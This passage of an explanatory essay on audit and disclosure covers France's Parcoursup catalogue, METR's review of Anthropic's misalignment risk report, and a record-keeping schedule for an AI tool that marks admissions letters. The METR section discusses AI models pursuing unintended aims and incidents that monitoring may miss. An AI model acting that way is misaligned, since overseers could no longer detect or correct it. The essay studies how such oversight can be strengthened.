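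The first chance to check the promise comes on 17 December, when the 2027 catalogue is due online, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Parcoursup 2027* (2026). That date was given before the announcement, so it may change. A journalist could open the pages of 50 random programmes and count how many give subject coefficients and cutoffs. The explanations can't be checked until programmes send their answers in 2027.

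### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much confidential access to an AI company can change an outsider's view. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training.

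If the file also describes incidents that the monitoring missed and the company left out of its summary, someone who read only the summary could be right about the current risk but too optimistic about the monitoring. That error would become more serious as models improved, because the limits on their ability would offer less protection.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, and METR warned the public without publishing them. An auditor of a French programme could similarly report that the published weights were wrong without revealing anyone's file. To allow this, the agreement between an organisation and its reviewer should let the reviewer state that confidential material changed its conclusion, and in which direction.

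Outsiders can't check such a warning, because they haven't seen the incidents. Even a reviewer with full access may not be able to settle the question if the company's own tests would have missed a higher risk. The reviewer also needs to choose some of the material, because a company that selects every example can leave out the worst ones, even by accident.

### A disclosure schedule for an admissions product

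Suppose a programme with 2,000 applicants and 100 places buys an AI product that reads motivation letters and proposes a mark out of 20 for each. The mark counts for 15% of the applicant's score, and the review committee can change it. The programme could adopt the following schedule.

| Component | Record kept | Who sees it | When | Sign of compliance on paper only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
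| Local ranking rules | Coefficients, cutoffs and corrections, with dates | Everyone | Before applications open, with any changes after the round | The published rules produce a different order from the real list, and no adjustments explain it |
| System prompt | Complete text sent to the model, in every version | Auditor; public | Auditor before marking, public after the round | The file has not changed although the product has |
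| Router and model | Exact version that marked each letter | Auditor; applicant for her own letter | Auditor during marking, applicant on request | Every entry has the same product name and no version |
| Filters | Each blocked letter and the rule that blocked it | Applicant; public for rates by language | Applicant at once, public after the round | No blocked letters among 2,000, or blocked letters with a mark of zero |
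| Retrieved documents and memory | Copy of the text the model received | Investigator | After a complaint | The log has only links, and the documents have since changed |
| Tools | Each call and its result | Investigator | After a complaint | The log shows that a tool ran, but not what it returned |
| Scaffolding | Version, length limits, retries and failures | Auditor | Before marking and after any change | The vendor tested a different build |
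| Review committee | Proposed mark, final mark and reason for any change | Applicant for her own marks; public for totals | Applicant with the decision, public after the round | Staff accept nearly every mark within a few seconds |

The public gets the marking criteria before applications open, but not the exact prompt, because applicants could use it to write letters to suit the model. This reason is weaker after the round, unless the programme plans to use the same prompt next year. In that case, it could give the prompt to an auditor and publish a summary.

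The vendor should keep the whole configuration fixed while the committee is marking, because applicants compete with one another. If it has to replace the model after 900 letters, it should tell the university before the change and mark all 2,000 again. Otherwise an applicant's result could depend on which model marked her letter.

Suppose an applicant finishes at rank 410, and the last offer goes to rank 400. With the decision, the university tells her that her letter got 8 out of 20, and that a 12 would have raised her total by 0.6 points and put her at rank 380. She then knows that the letter mattered, but not why it got an 8. She complains, and an investigator finds in the tool's record that the text-extraction program had lost her second page. The committee can then mark the full letter and correct her rank.

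A log that showed only "text extraction: successful" would have hidden the fault. The university should therefore test the records before it needs them by choosing ten applicants at random and trying to reconstruct how each got her mark. It can also hold back part of the vendor's fee until an auditor has rerun 100 stored letters through the stored configuration and got the same marks, apart from the normal variation between runs.
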